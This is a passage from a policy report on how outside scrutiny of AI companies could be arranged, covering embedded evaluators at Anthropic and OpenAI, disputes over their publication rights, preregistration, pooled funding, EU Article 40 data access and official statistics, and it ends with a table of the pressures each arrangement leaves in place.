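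### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Leading AI companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. METR began work at Anthropic in October, as the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November.

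These evaluators don't cover economic or political effects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* limits their work to whether models behave as intended, whether safeguards work and whether monitoring would catch a failure. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei had earlier called for compulsory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Automated research could greatly affect growth, but evaluators would examine it as a danger. Neither company's published plans include any check on its estimates of job losses or its political influence.

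The negotiations still show what economists could expect if they asked for similar access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports.

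Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. The company can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, for example, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, but welcomes the programme and thinks the evaluators are well chosen.

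*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that Apollo obtained the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Economists should seek the same right. They could then report, for example, that a company had refused to supply data on business customers, and readers could take that into account when judging the study.

Who pays the evaluators is a harder problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they do other significant business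 with.

Even evaluators who control their own reports may soften them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but told readers that some of their choices reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again. An evaluator who depends on invitations will have this worry even if the company never mentions it.

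Company staff may be cautious too. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

Even so, an embedded economist could read the company's list of finished studies and report how many it published, which no outsider can do now.

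### Registration and a right to publish

Public registration could supply the same number without an outsider working inside the company. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered at the start. An AI company could register each question and planned analysis before its economists saw the data. If it registered 20 studies and published 14, anyone could see that six were unpublished.

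Preregistration would be harder to enforce than in medicine, because the company's staff can look at usage data whenever they like. They could run an analysis, see a good result and then register the study. To prevent this, the company could register a question in March about conversations that won't take place until May. Registration still wouldn't reveal any questions that managers had told economists to avoid.

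A contractual right to publish directly addresses the problem of companies blocking papers. The contract could give the company 30 days to object on listed grounds, such as privacy, and send disputes to an outside arbitrator. Anthropic's contracts with Stanford, Oxford and METR come fairly close to this, although Anthropic made the final decision on which data to share. Company economists would also need protection from being fired for using this right.

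### Funding at arm's length

Companies could pay into a common fund and let an independent board choose the projects. The Health Effects Institute in Boston was set up in a similar way in 1980 to study pollution from cars. Its money came from both carmakers and the American government, so no single carmaker could cancel a study by withdrawing its support.

At the Exchange's rates, 100 six-month projects would cost $7 million, not including the cost of preparing the data. The $7 million is 2% of Anthropic's $350 million commitment to policy trials and research, so cost is not the main obstacle. A fund still couldn't buy data that companies refuse to release.

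### Access by law

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already gives some researchers a legal way to get company data. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. The regulator can then require a platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. Under such a rule, Meta would have had to explain to a regulator why it was withholding its network data.

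This part of the law applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot that doesn't qualify as either isn't covered. Researchers must also be studying "systemic risks", which explicitly include harm to elections and fundamental rights but not harm to jobs or wages. The law is therefore better suited to research on AI's political effects than on its economic ones.

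*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report from the American digital rights group CDT, instead recommends that AI companies build tools for people to donate their own conversations to researchers, and that legislators protect people's right to donate them even without the company's help. Donation respects users' choices and needs less cooperation from companies, but people who donate may differ from other users.

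### Official statistics from company records

A statistics office could collect usage records from every large AI supplier, match business accounts to employers' payroll records, and publish totals by industry and region. It could then see whether the translators in the earlier example had lost their jobs or merely changed supplier. Several countries already build official price statistics from supermarkets' checkout records.

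Personal accounts would be harder to match to employers. The office would also need to check how each company classified its conversations, or it would repeat the companies' errors. And it would answer to a government, which may have its own reasons to delay bad news about jobs.

### What can researchers do without company data?

University researchers have already used payroll records and job advertisements to study AI's effects on young workers. Others are pooling conversations that users agreed to share. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere built from seven existing datasets. It contains 24,521 conversations with 52 models from several companies. The sample is about a tenth the size of the one in one of the Claude studies, and the data ends in 2025, but researchers can use it to compare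 rival products, which they could not do with any single company's records.

Independent institutes mostly study the technology and its possible effects. Epoch AI uses public information to track computing power and AI capabilities, METR measures what AI systems can do, and Forethought analyses scenarios such as AI-enabled coups. METR and Forethought rely mainly on donations. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models.

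An institute funded by donations can still have ties to the industry. Epoch has received major support from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch also does paid work for AI companies. In January 2025, it acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier. Institutes that depend on neither company data nor company money are freer to publish, but they still need donors who care about the same questions.

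### Which pressures remain?

Legal access to data and a fund that no company controls would together remove most of the pressure on academics. They would remove much less of the pressure on a company's own economists, who would still depend on their managers for promotion. The table shows which pressures would remain under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Question choice | Data access | Blocked release | Self-censorship |
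|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude data pilot | Researchers choose, but Anthropic picks the researchers | Summaries only, without business accounts | Possible on four grounds | Remains for groups that want more data |
| Economic Futures | Anthropic picks the winners | No special access | No review in the published terms | Remains for people who want another grant |
| Economic Research Exchange | OpenAI favours its own priorities | Approved data, under a non-disclosure agreement | Possible through OpenAI's review | Remains |
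| Meta 2020 partnership | Academics chose, within Meta's limits | Meta kept the raw data | Possible on privacy or legal grounds | Reduced, because Meta didn't pay the academics |
| Embedded evaluators | Limited to safety | Deep, but the company sets limits | Redactions remain | Remains for evaluators who need to return |
| Registration | Remains | Remains | Visible, but still possible | Remains |
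| Contractual right to publish | Remains | Remains | Possible only on agreed grounds | Reduced if staff are safe from dismissal |
| Pooled funding | Passes to an independent board | Remains | Reduced | Reduced |
| Legal access (Article 40) | Limited to systemic risks | Much better, with exceptions for trade secrets | Mostly removed | Mostly removed for academics |
| Official statistics | Passes to the government | Much better | Passes to the government | Company pressure falls, political pressure may grow |
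| Independent institutes | Depends on donors | Remains | Mostly removed, unless a contract restricts them | Depends on donors |
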